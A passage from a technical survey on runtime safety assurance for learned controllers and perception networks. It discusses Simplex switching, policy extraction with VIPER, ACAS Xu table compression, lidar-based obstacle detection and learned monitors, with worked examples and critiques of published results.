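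Hobbs and colleagues describe several drawbacks of sudden switching, including wear on the machinery, discomfort for passengers in a car that can only intervene by braking as hard as possible, and chatter, in which the output jumps back and forth near the boundary. They say continuous correction removes chatter but requires more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* takes almost the opposite position. It lists chatter as a weakness of safety filters, which include barrier functions, and recommends Simplex for systems with little computing power. The two accounts are probably compatible, because a filter's smoothness in theory depends on frequent updates and clean measurements, while a Simplex monitor can avoid chatter if it waits before handing control back.

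The choice also affects how much software has to meet the higher integrity level. A switching monitor compares a few numbers and selects one of two commands. A filter that adjusts steering and braking together needs an optimisation solver that always finishes in time. Switching also makes it easier to avoid unnecessary interventions. The designers of Auto GCAS wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up.

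### When the learned controller can have control back

After a switch, the simplest rule is to return control to the network as soon as the monitor's check passes again. Suppose the fallback controller takes over at 20 m/s with a gap of 63 m, and the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², which is better than the worst case. About one second later, the car is at 16.4 m/s with a gap of 44.8 m, just enough to pass the check at that speed. If the network still has the fault that caused the switch, it accelerates, the next check fails, and the brakes come on again, so the car remains safe but lurches towards the obstacle.

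Hobbs and colleagues call this an unlatched design. In a latched design, the fallback controller stays in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. Other systems require a person to assess the problem or supervise a restart before the original controller can take over again.

Frequent switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own, because each switch can add a disturbance before the previous one has died away. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore uses the average dwell time, a limit on how often a system may switch, to decide when the learned controller can return. The monitor records when the fallback controller took over and keeps it active until it has stabilised the system. For the car, designers could require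 five seconds under the fallback controller and a gap 20 m larger than the minimum.

However, a stable state only shows that the machine has recovered. The fault in the learned controller may remain, especially if it comes from a kind of input that was not in the network's training data and that the network is still receiving.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The aircraft steered by this estimate. Collins Aerospace, which worked on the demonstration, says it used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and was part of a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. The design followed ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft.

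The system had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily, since a stationary aircraft on a runway is itself a hazard. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examines TaxiNet, a Boeing network with the same task. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline.

Three conventional monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred monitor tracked the aircraft's movement from GPS velocity. Another used ordinary image processing to detect the painted line, and corrected the GPS monitor's position. If neither was available, an inertial monitor calculated the movement from measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate. A selector always used the estimate with the highest confidence.

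A contingency manager then chose a normal, slow or halt command based on the aircraft's predicted position, including where the aircraft would stop if it braked. This applies the idea of the recoverable set, with stopping on the pavement as the safe end state. The slow command could avoid some unnecessary stops, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and allows time for the network's estimate to be corrected and the monitors' estimates to become more certain. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both were correct.

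A fourth monitor checked whether the network's current input resembled its training data. The system used the result to decide when to hand control back after a temporary command to slow or halt.

To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no number of runs and no rates of missed or false interventions, so the demonstration shows that such a system can work but gives little evidence of how often it would fail. The team also knew about the fault in advance. Still, the system responded correctly without anyone having to understand why the network went wrong.

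### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that the car never reaches the obstacle is about a mathematical model of the car, so it applies to the real car only if the real car never behaves worse than the model. The table shows how far the switching point at 20 m/s would have to move if each assumption were relaxed separately.

| What the monitor allows for | Gap at which it must switch |
|---|---|
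| The original assumptions | 63.7 m |
| It might miss one check | 67.4 m |
| The measured gap could be 2 m too long and the measured speed 0.5 m/s too low | 68.5 m |
| Braking is only 3.5 m/s², for example on a 5% downhill slope | 71.0 m |
| The car keeps accelerating at 3 m/s² during the 0.5 s braking delay | 71.9 m |

None of these changes is extreme, but each adds more than the 3.7 m that the control cycle added. Designers can include any of them in the calculation if they anticipate it and can put a limit on it.

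The model of the machine's motion can become wrong while the machine is in use. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex was designed for software faults, and that a physical failure can change the machine's behaviour so much that the original design no longer works. If a brake fault reduced the car's deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s², a monitor that still switched at 63.7 m could let the car hit the obstacle at about 37 km/h.

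Engineers also have to assume limits on disturbances such as wind, slopes and the movements of other road users. They can then calculate the recoverable set for the worst disturbance within those limits, although wider limits make the set smaller. Some changes are too abrupt for this calculation to cover. *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) considers systems whose safety constraints suddenly change while they are running, and notes that the standard remedy, redesigning the controller on the spot, is usually too slow. If a crate falls off a lorry 40 m ahead of a car that needs 60 m to stop, the car is immediately outside its recoverable set, although its own position and speed have not changed. A faster response can reduce the damage, but no switching rule can stop the car in time.

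The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements of the machine's state. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that it would have them, when a typical measurement was the angle of a pendulum. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty inertial navigation system in an F-16 could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system has separate checks to prevent this. On a public road, an obstacle must be recognised before the distance to it can be measured, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the monitor may then need machine learning of its own.

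Finally, the monitor and the fallback controller must run on time in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection, however good the proofs are. The learned controller could cause such a failure by overwriting the monitor's memory or using up the processor's time. Sha and colleagues therefore gave each subsystem its own memory and suggested giving the trusted software higher priority on the processor. In 2008, Sha proposed building the trusted part directly into a programmable chip, where operating system faults could not affect it.

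## Can one of the two models be made from the other?

Engineers designed the surrogates described so far separately from the learned component, but they can also make one model from the other. If a network does the job well, they can extract from it a simpler model that is easier to verify. If they have a trusted calculation that is too large or slow to run on the machine, they can train a network to approximate it and check the network against the original.

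Fidelity, or how closely the copy reproduces the original's outputs, is the easiest property to measure in both cases, but it is not enough to support a safety claim.

### Extracting a decision tree from a network

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers train the teacher first, then record its outputs for a large set of inputs and train the student on those input-output pairs. They then compare the two models on new inputs.

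The student is often a smaller network, but a decision tree is easier to verify. A tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the gap is less than 60 m, and gives an output at the end of each branch. A solver, a program that searches for violations of a stated rule, can check the branches one by one.

Distilling a controller is harder than distilling a model that only labels inputs. A student that copies the teacher slightly wrongly may steer the machine into states the teacher never visits, where it has no examples to learn from. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in an algorithm called VIPER:

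1. The teacher controls the system, and the algorithm records each state and the action the teacher chose.
2. The algorithm trains a tree on these examples.
3. The tree controls the system, and the algorithm labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have chosen.
4. The algorithm adds the new examples to the old ones, trains another tree and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best.

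VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake would be costly. It selects training examples in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the teacher expects from state s, and Q(s, a) is what it expects after taking action a first. The minimum is over all possible actions, so w(s) is the cost of the worst one. For a car with 200 m of clear road, every action leads to much the same result and w is small. If the road is clear for only 61 m, the wrong action causes a crash and w is large.

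Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What they verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 | How much five sample states could change without changing the action |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
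| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing reported |

Without the weighting, the Pong tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. Analysing the smaller tree took under three seconds for each of the five states. Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same states with a network trained for the same game, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

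*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several controllers acting together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that other trees can offer a better trade-off between size and performance than VIPER's. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), extracted trees perform poorly when the teacher is hard to approximate with a tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow a deep tree's calculations themselves, even though each decision follows explicit rules. A human reviewer would therefore learn little from reading a tree with hundreds of nodes, even though a solver can verify it.

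The Pong tree's task is also easier than it might seem, because its inputs are the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which something else has to extract from the screen. Recent methods often use a deep network for that step, so a camera-based system would still depend on a learned component even if its decision rule were a verified tree.

### Why a faithful copy can still be unsafe

Suppose a tree agrees with the stopping-distance network on 99.9% of test images. At ten estimates per second, the two would differ about 36 times per hour. Those differences could all occur in rare situations, such as the first minutes of rain after a dry month, and the average agreement would still be 99.9%.

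Bastani and colleagues prove that the student with higher fidelity can be the worse of two students. In their example, a controller moves along a line of states. The teacher moves left until it reaches one state where it turns down and collects a large reward. A student that always moves left agrees with the teacher everywhere except in that state, and earns nothing. A student that always moves right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but collects a reward nearly as large at the other end of the line.

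Perfect fidelity would not be enough either, because the copy would contain all of the original's errors. If the network mistakes a certain kind of wet road for a dry one, so does a perfect copy. Similarly, in the pole-balancing task, both the network and its tree earned the maximum score, but neither was stable, meaning neither could be relied on to bring the pole to rest upright. To earn that score, they only had to keep the pole above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues had to extract another tree from a conventional controller designed for stability, and proved that this tree was stable in a small region around the upright position.

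Extraction can also add errors. The 31-node tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in tests, but a solver found that it could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues corrected the mistake by adding one node to the tree by hand, then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

That proof could justify a higher integrity level. It shows that the tree meets the requirement that the paddle never misses the ball. It does not involve the network, so it would hold however the tree was produced. Extraction helps only by producing a candidate small enough to verify, and engineers still need a precise requirement and a trustworthy model of how the system moves. Bastani and colleagues could not prove the same property for Atari Pong because they had no equations for the game's motion.

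### Rewriting the rule as ordinary software

Engineers can also do the extraction themselves. They study which inputs affect the network's output and how, check whether the pattern has a sound physical reason, and write the rule as conventional software. They then specify, review and test it like any other program, so none of the evidence for the rule comes from the network.

Suppose the engineers find that the stopping-distance network relies mainly on how strongly the road reflects light, because wet roads are shinier. They might write a rule that assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² if the reflection is above some threshold or the temperature is below 3 °C, and 6 m/s² otherwise. At 20 m/s, the car would then allow 60 m or about 43 m to stop. Before relying on the shorter distance, the engineers would have to show that the rule never assumes 6 m/s² on a road with poor grip. Wet leaves and loose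 gravel might reflect too little light to trigger the lower deceleration, so the engineers would have to change the rule before it could support a safety claim.

A reviewer can notice this kind of problem in a written rule, such as one that identifies bears by the snow behind them. The Bureau of Indian Standards report supports the general approach. Where a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output, it calls for a transparent and sufficiently complete model that developers can show is compatible with functional safety requirements. It also warns that repeated training on common observations steers a model away from rare but real behaviour. Engineers who take a rule from a network therefore have to look for cases missing from the network's training data.

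The approach works only if the rule is short enough to write down, and a network that uses thousands of small visual cues may have no such rule.

### Replacing a trusted table with a network

The best-studied example of the opposite direction is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the expected cost of each advisory for a grid of situations and stored the results in lookup tables. The grid's dimensions are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

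The tables are too big for most aircraft computers. There are five, one for each possible previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that each table covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 MB, for a total of 4.7 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) mentions a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB.

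The networks match the tables least often in the situations that matter most, where the table advises a turn. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92–99% of the time when the table's advisory was clear of conflict, but only 57–70% of the time when it was a turn. An overall average can hide this gap. If 95% of situations needed no turn, a network that agreed on 98% of those and 60% of the rest would still score 96%.

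A disagreement is not necessarily dangerous. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes do better than the table, because its output varies smoothly between grid points. But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters between aircraft instead of single advisories and found that the compressed system could fail to prevent a collision, even with perfect sensors, instant responses and another aircraft that flies straight. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues argue that nobody can certify such an approximation for use on aircraft without exhaustively verifying that it is safe.

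### Keeping the table where the network is unproven

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the table. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could output only advisories that the table gives at the corners. For example, if the table gives a strong left turn at every corner, the network must output a strong left turn throughout the box, but if the corners differ, any of their advisories is acceptable.

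The system keeps the table entries, called a "safety net", for the boxes where the proof failed. In flight, a check module determines whether the current situation falls in one of those boxes. If it does, the system uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network.

The proofs cover only one slice of the input space, in which the aircraft are already at the same height and fly at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. This slice has 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate method processed them in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers then spent at least two days on the boxes it could not settle.

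Christensen and colleagues report that the retained entries took up 162 kB with one network design and 39 kB with another. Storing two opposite corners of a three-dimensional box takes 24 bytes, so the proof probably failed for about 2% of the boxes with the first design and 0.5% with the second. These shares are rough estimates because published figures for the retained part are inconsistent.

Even so, the figure of 98% or more applies to only one slice of the system. The table has 12 values, and therefore 11 intervals, for each aircraft's speed, so covering every combination of speeds would take 121 times as many boxes, or about 37 million. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need at least eight months on the same hardware. Damour and colleagues argued that the speeds they chose are usually the worst case, but the safety claim would have to support that extra assumption.

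The published sizes of the whole hybrid are also inconsistent. Christensen and colleagues give 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks in the two designs, while Boniol and colleagues put the networks and safety net together at 65 MB or more for each of the five tables. Both would fit into 512 MB but are far larger than the original 45 networks.

Christensen and colleagues built a newer version that avoids the difficult proofs. Before each decision, their system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point. The network then has only a finite number of possible inputs, so they could test every one and store the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had suggested a similar way to verify the ACAS Xu networks. The table shows Christensen and colleagues' results for two simplified public systems, one for turning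 advisories and one for climbing and descending advisories.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points tested | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

A worse network would make the system larger but no less accurate, because it would need more stored corrections. The safety claim therefore doesn't depend on how well the network was trained. However, the guarantee covers only the grid points. It does not establish that the nearest grid point's advisory is right for a situation between grid points. The real ACAS X systems also have far more grid points than these simplified versions.

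Boniol and colleagues found that a network may not be necessary. They compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, which work like decision trees but store identical branches only once. The result reproduces the table's advisory at every grid point and takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or about 12 MB in total. On a desktop computer, it took 0.45 µs per decision on average, compared with 1.6 µs for the networks. The diagrams become about 1.5 million lines of code, too many to review by hand, but Boniol and colleagues checked the code's output against every table entry. The main drawback is that the diagrams keep only the best advisory and discard the costs, which ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft are nearby.

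An exact copy also repeats any mistakes in the table. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten properties that Katz and colleagues had proposed for the networks, and four of the ten failed in at least one table. Some of these failures may reflect badly chosen properties rather than dangerous advisories, and Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties are correct. Until someone settles that, agreement with the tables shows only that the copy is as safe as the original.

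### Making a network overestimate

Some trusted calculations have too many possible inputs to check one by one. If errors in one direction are harmless, engineers can instead train a network that errs in that direction with high probability. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, apply this to braking distance, where an overestimate is safe. They use "surrogate" to mean the network.

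If f(x) is the trusted calculation and g(x) is the network's approximation, the system uses g(x) + δ, where δ is a fixed shift. The result is unsafe only if it is still below f(x). Suppose the network's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 m. A shift of 3.1 m would then reduce the share of underestimates from half to 0.1%, but it would also lengthen every estimate by 3.1 m, including those already too long.

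Real errors rarely follow such a neat curve, so engineers need to measure the share of underestimates. They run both models on n new inputs and find that a fraction p̂ of the shifted estimates are too low. Ducoffe and colleagues use Bernstein-type inequalities to bound the true share, p, from a sample like this. In one common version, with confidence 1 − α,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂(1 − p̂) ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

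If 100 of 100,000 estimates are too low, p̂ is 0.1%, and engineers can be 99% confident that p is below 0.15%. To reduce the accuracy lost to the shift, Ducoffe and colleagues also designed a training objective that favors overestimates. Ducoffe (2022) describes the same approach for the landing distance of a small Cessna aircraft.

Whether 0.15% is good enough depends on how often the system uses the network. If an aircraft calculates its landing distance once per flight, up to about one landing in 700 would rely on an underestimate. A car that makes ten estimates per second could produce an underestimate roughly every 70 seconds.

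The bound also assumes that inputs in service follow the same distribution as the test inputs, and it applies only to the average over that distribution. Like high fidelity, it allows all the errors to fall in one rare situation, such as a short, wet runway. The provable overestimate mentioned with the stopping-distance example gives a stronger guarantee, because its proof covers every input.

### Comparing the two directions

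Either direction can produce a model that runs quickly. Choosing an action with VIPER's decision trees for Pong took at most 16 comparisons, and if the tree replaces the network, the system doesn't need to run the network. A network that approximates a table has to run in every cycle, along with the check for stored corrections, but even 46 µs is a tiny part of the one second that ACAS Xu has for each decision.

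Neither direction produces two independent models. If engineers used an extracted tree to check the network it came from, the two would agree on many of the network's mistakes, and many of the alarms would come from places where the tree had copied the network badly. Once verified, the tree makes more sense as a fallback controller or a replacement for the network. The ACAS Xu hybrid does not need independence to catch the network's copying errors, because its developers find them before the aircraft flies. The hybrid offers no protection against errors in the table, and a safety case cannot count the network and the table as two separate safeguards.

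The biggest difference is in verification. An extracted model has no trusted original, so engineers have to prove that it meets the safety requirement, which takes a precise requirement and a model of the machine's motion. With an approximation, they only have to compare its outputs with the original's, provided that someone has already established that the original is safe. The comparison is simple, but the work grows quickly with the number of inputs, since each additional variable with 12 possible values multiplies it by 12. This makes it infeasible for camera images. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and there is no trusted table of what each one shows.

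## What if no simple model can do the learned component's task?

Nobody has written a short, reviewable program that recognises pedestrians in camera images, although a formula can bound a stopping distance and a decision tree can play Pong. Pedestrians vary in height, clothing and posture, some carry umbrellas or push prams, and parked cars hide parts of them. Engineers use neural networks for this task because they could not write rules for it, so they cannot write a surrogate that does the whole task either.

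The surrogate may not have to do the whole task. To avoid a collision, a car has to detect that something solid is in its way, but it can brake without knowing whether the object is a pedestrian, a cow or a crate. If engineers can find a narrower task that is enough for safety and simple enough to program, the surrogate can do that and leave the rest to the network. Otherwise, the only available monitor may be another learned model, which is much harder to justify.

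### Finding obstacles without naming them

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works out how little a car has to perceive to avoid a collision. A route is safe if it stays outside the combined area of all the obstacles, so the car does not need to tell them apart. It can ignore an obstacle completely hidden behind another, because avoiding the nearer one avoids both. Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is dangerous, so that error needs a strict limit, whereas underestimating it only reduces performance.

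They then analysed Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers pointing at different angles, so it measures a column of points in each direction. The lowest laser hits the road near the car, and higher ones hit it further away until one hits an obstacle. The algorithm works up the column, calculating the slope from each point to the next. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks that point and every point above it as an obstacle.

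This provably finds any upright obstacle tall enough for two lasers to hit. Let α be the slope of the line from the last point on the road to the lowest point on the obstacle. The slope changes from 0° to α at that lowest point, and from α to 90° at the next point up. The two changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. If only one laser hits the obstacle, α must exceed that threshold for the obstacle to be found. For example, if the last road point is 2 m in front of the obstacle, the laser must hit the obstacle at least 35 cm above the road.

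The guarantee has three conditions:

- Every pulse that hits something solid within range must return a measurable reflection. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can prevent this, and so can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a laser to hit. For the lidar in a public data set from Waymo, a self-driving car company, this means less than 20 cm at a distance of 75 m.
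- At least one laser must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The nearest such point for Waymo's main lidar is 6.7 m away, so the car needs other sensors for closer obstacles.

The obstacle must also be tall enough. For Waymo's lidar, the calculated minimum height stayed below 0.5 m at every distance up to 75 m, including for surfaces leaning at 60° and for obstacles raised 27 cm off the road, like the body of a car. A person lying on the road would probably be lower than 0.5 m, so the car might have to get closer before detection was certain. Bansal and colleagues assume that a safety standard will set the minimum height cars must detect.

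### The test on recorded traffic

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes, which they chose at random from 202 in the Waymo data. They counted an obstacle as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of its width and overestimated its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Labelled obstacles | 98,224 |
| Far enough away to meet the road-point condition | 93,030 |
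| At risk of colliding with the car | 7,565 |
| Detected, according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses | 163 |
| Misses remaining after manual review | 0 |

In a manual review, the team attributed 153 of the apparent misses to inaccurate labels, which were larger than the real obstacle or offset from it. In the other ten, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. Both explanations are plausible, and a car would brake for a vehicle whether it was detected as one box or two. However, the result of zero misses depends on this review; without it, the miss rate is 2.2%. The team was judging its own analysis, and it reviewed only the apparent misses, so the review could only improve the score.

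The sample is also effectively smaller than 7,565 obstacles, because it counts the same vehicle again in each frame. The ten split detections, for example, all came from one vehicle. If the obstacles had been independent, a test with no misses would have shown with 95% confidence that the true miss rate was below 0.04%. With only sixteen scenes, the test supports a much weaker claim, and only for clear weather.

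### Using the detector as a surrogate

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete system that the same team built around the algorithm. Ordinary self-driving software, including its neural networks, drives the car. In parallel, the lidar algorithm produces its own list of obstacles, and a monitor checks whether the networks have detected each one. If they have missed one that the car could hit before it can stop, the monitor applies the brakes. This is a Simplex design in which a perception error triggers the switch.

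Bansal and colleagues chose this error because of four fatal crashes that American investigators had examined. In three, the automated system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The narrower task would have been relevant in all four, but four crashes are a small sample, and an undetected obstacle was not necessarily the main cause of each.

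The guarantee holds only up to a certain speed, because the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If D is that distance minus a safety margin, L is the computing delay and a is the deceleration, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for a simulated car with a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and a margin of 0.1 m. This implies that detection was certain only up to about 21 m, even though the lidar had a range of 100 m. The simulated lidar had 32 lasers with wide gaps between them, and the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 m high.

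The table shows how the limit changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Highest guaranteed speed |
|---|---|
| As published | 64 km/h |
| The delay is 0.048 s, and the obstacle is 1.2 m closer than measured | 61 km/h |
| Haze reduces the lidar's range to 10 m | 44 km/h |
| The delay is 0.5 s and the deceleration is 4 m/s², as in the stopping-distance example | 40 km/h |

The delay of 0.048 s is the sum of the longest computing times the team measured for the safety software, and 1.2 m is roughly the distance error that the Waymo test accepted at this range. In dense fog, the lidar's range would fall to about 1 m, which is less than its height above the road, so there would be no guarantee at any speed. A better lidar would raise the limit to 81 km/h, even with the cautious delay and braking in the last row, if detection were certain up to 75 m, as calculated for Waymo's lidar and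 obstacles at least 0.5 m high.

To test the system, the team ran 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stationary vehicle from different distances and at different speeds. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the neural networks' output. At the three speeds below the limit, these runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked fully from the start. Some still ended in a crash because a car travelling at 15 m/s cannot stop within 10 m. Above the limit, the runs with the deleted vehicle ended in a crash more often than those with immediate braking.

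These results support the calculation, but the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The proof covers only the part of the algorithm that separates obstacles from the road, not the later steps that filter out noise and group points. Those steps reduce false alarms, but Bansal and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

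The narrower task also leaves other errors uncorrected. If a deer jumps into the road and the networks miss it, the monitor brakes. Once the networks detect the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the driving software then decides to hit it. That might be the right decision if swerving or braking would cause a worse crash, but the surrogate cannot determine whether it is. So the safety claim can cover only obstacles that the networks fail to detect. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies a similar design to air taxis, which also have to detect obstacles during takeoff and landing.

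### A learned monitor for unfamiliar images

Some systems have to distinguish pedestrians from other objects. An automatic emergency brake that reacted to every solid object might stop a car for a plastic bag, and the driver behind might not stop in time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes only for pedestrians. It runs in a simulator and is designed for easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

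When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a safety cage checks the result before the car brakes. Most of the cage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of 1,024 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Because it has learned to do this only for its training images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the cage rejects the image. A few handwritten rules then check for physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian.

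Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 scenarios with simulated pedestrians and 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. They trained the system with three of the eight pedestrian figures and kept the others for testing. They turned the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 m away because its results at close range were highly unreliable.

This cage prevents the car from braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver would have almost no chance to counteract. Perception Simplex protects against the opposite error. When the cage rejects an object, the car does not brake for it, so wrongly rejecting a real pedestrian creates a different hazard. SMIRK also never reconsiders a rejected object, so if a single image of a pedestrian looks unfamiliar before braking starts, the system will not brake for that person at all. This is acceptable only because SMIRK assists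 a human driver, who is still responsible for braking.

The requirements allow the pedestrian recognition component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. A network that misses a person in one image is likely to miss them in the next, because successive images show the same person in the same clothes against nearly the same background. At a 7% miss rate, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row is therefore higher than the figure of about one in 600,000 that would apply if misses were independent.

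### A learned monitor for bad conditions

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous, and a network can also fail on a familiar one. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, based mainly at the University of York, therefore trained a monitor to predict how well a network will perform. The network reads speed-limit signs and was 98% accurate on 4,110 clear images. The team added haze and blur to these images, each at five levels including zero, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images.

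To add haze, they mixed each pixel's colour x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε is the intensity of the haze. They then measured the network's accuracy for each combination and sorted the combinations into three classes:

| Network's accuracy | Combinations | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limit its speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop or hand over to a person |

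Finally, they trained a second network to predict the class from a single image. It was right 92% of the time, while a monitor that always chose "drive normally" would have been right about 60% of the time.

However, the 92% figure is probably too high for new signs. Vardal and colleagues added the haze and blur before shuffling the images and dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly every test image would have had other versions of the same photograph in the training set. Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to a needless stop and to a failure to stop when the network can barely read the signs.

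Even a perfect version of this monitor would assess only the conditions, not each answer, so the network could still misread up to 30% of signs in the class where the car drives normally. Vardal and colleagues chose these thresholds as an illustration, and a real system would need thresholds derived from its own hazard analysis. They also suggest that a monitor of continuous video could wait for several high-risk images before giving a warning, which would reduce false interventions but delay the response.

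### Can a learned monitor have the higher integrity level?

The argument for a learned monitor is that its task can be easier than that of the network it monitors. Judging whether an image is hazy is easier than reading a sign through the haze, and a simpler task may need a smaller network and less data. The monitor can also be easier to test. If it only has to act when conditions become dangerous, engineers can count its failures per demand, and they can stage demands by degrading images. By the earlier testing arithmetic, 460 independent demands without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the monitor fails less than once in 100 demands, which is the upper limit for SIL 2. If the monitor is a network with only a few numerical inputs, engineers could even verify it for every possible input, as they have done with approximations of ACAS Xu.

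The arguments against assigning an integrity level to a learned monitor are stronger when the monitor works on images. Like the network it watches, a learned monitor lacks a complete specification and a reviewable design. If those gaps prevent the original network from earning an integrity level, they should prevent the monitor from earning one too.

Staged demands are also a poor substitute for real ones. The monitor matters most in situations that nobody thought to include in the training data, and engineers cannot stage what they have not thought of. The York monitor's accuracy for haze and blur is no evidence of its accuracy in low sun or on a sign half covered in snow. SMIRK's test plan has 38 scenarios and a slightly altered copy of each, and 50 of these 76 include pedestrians. Even if those 50 were a random sample of real encounters, passing them all would show with 95% confidence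 only that the system fails in less than about 6% of real encounters.

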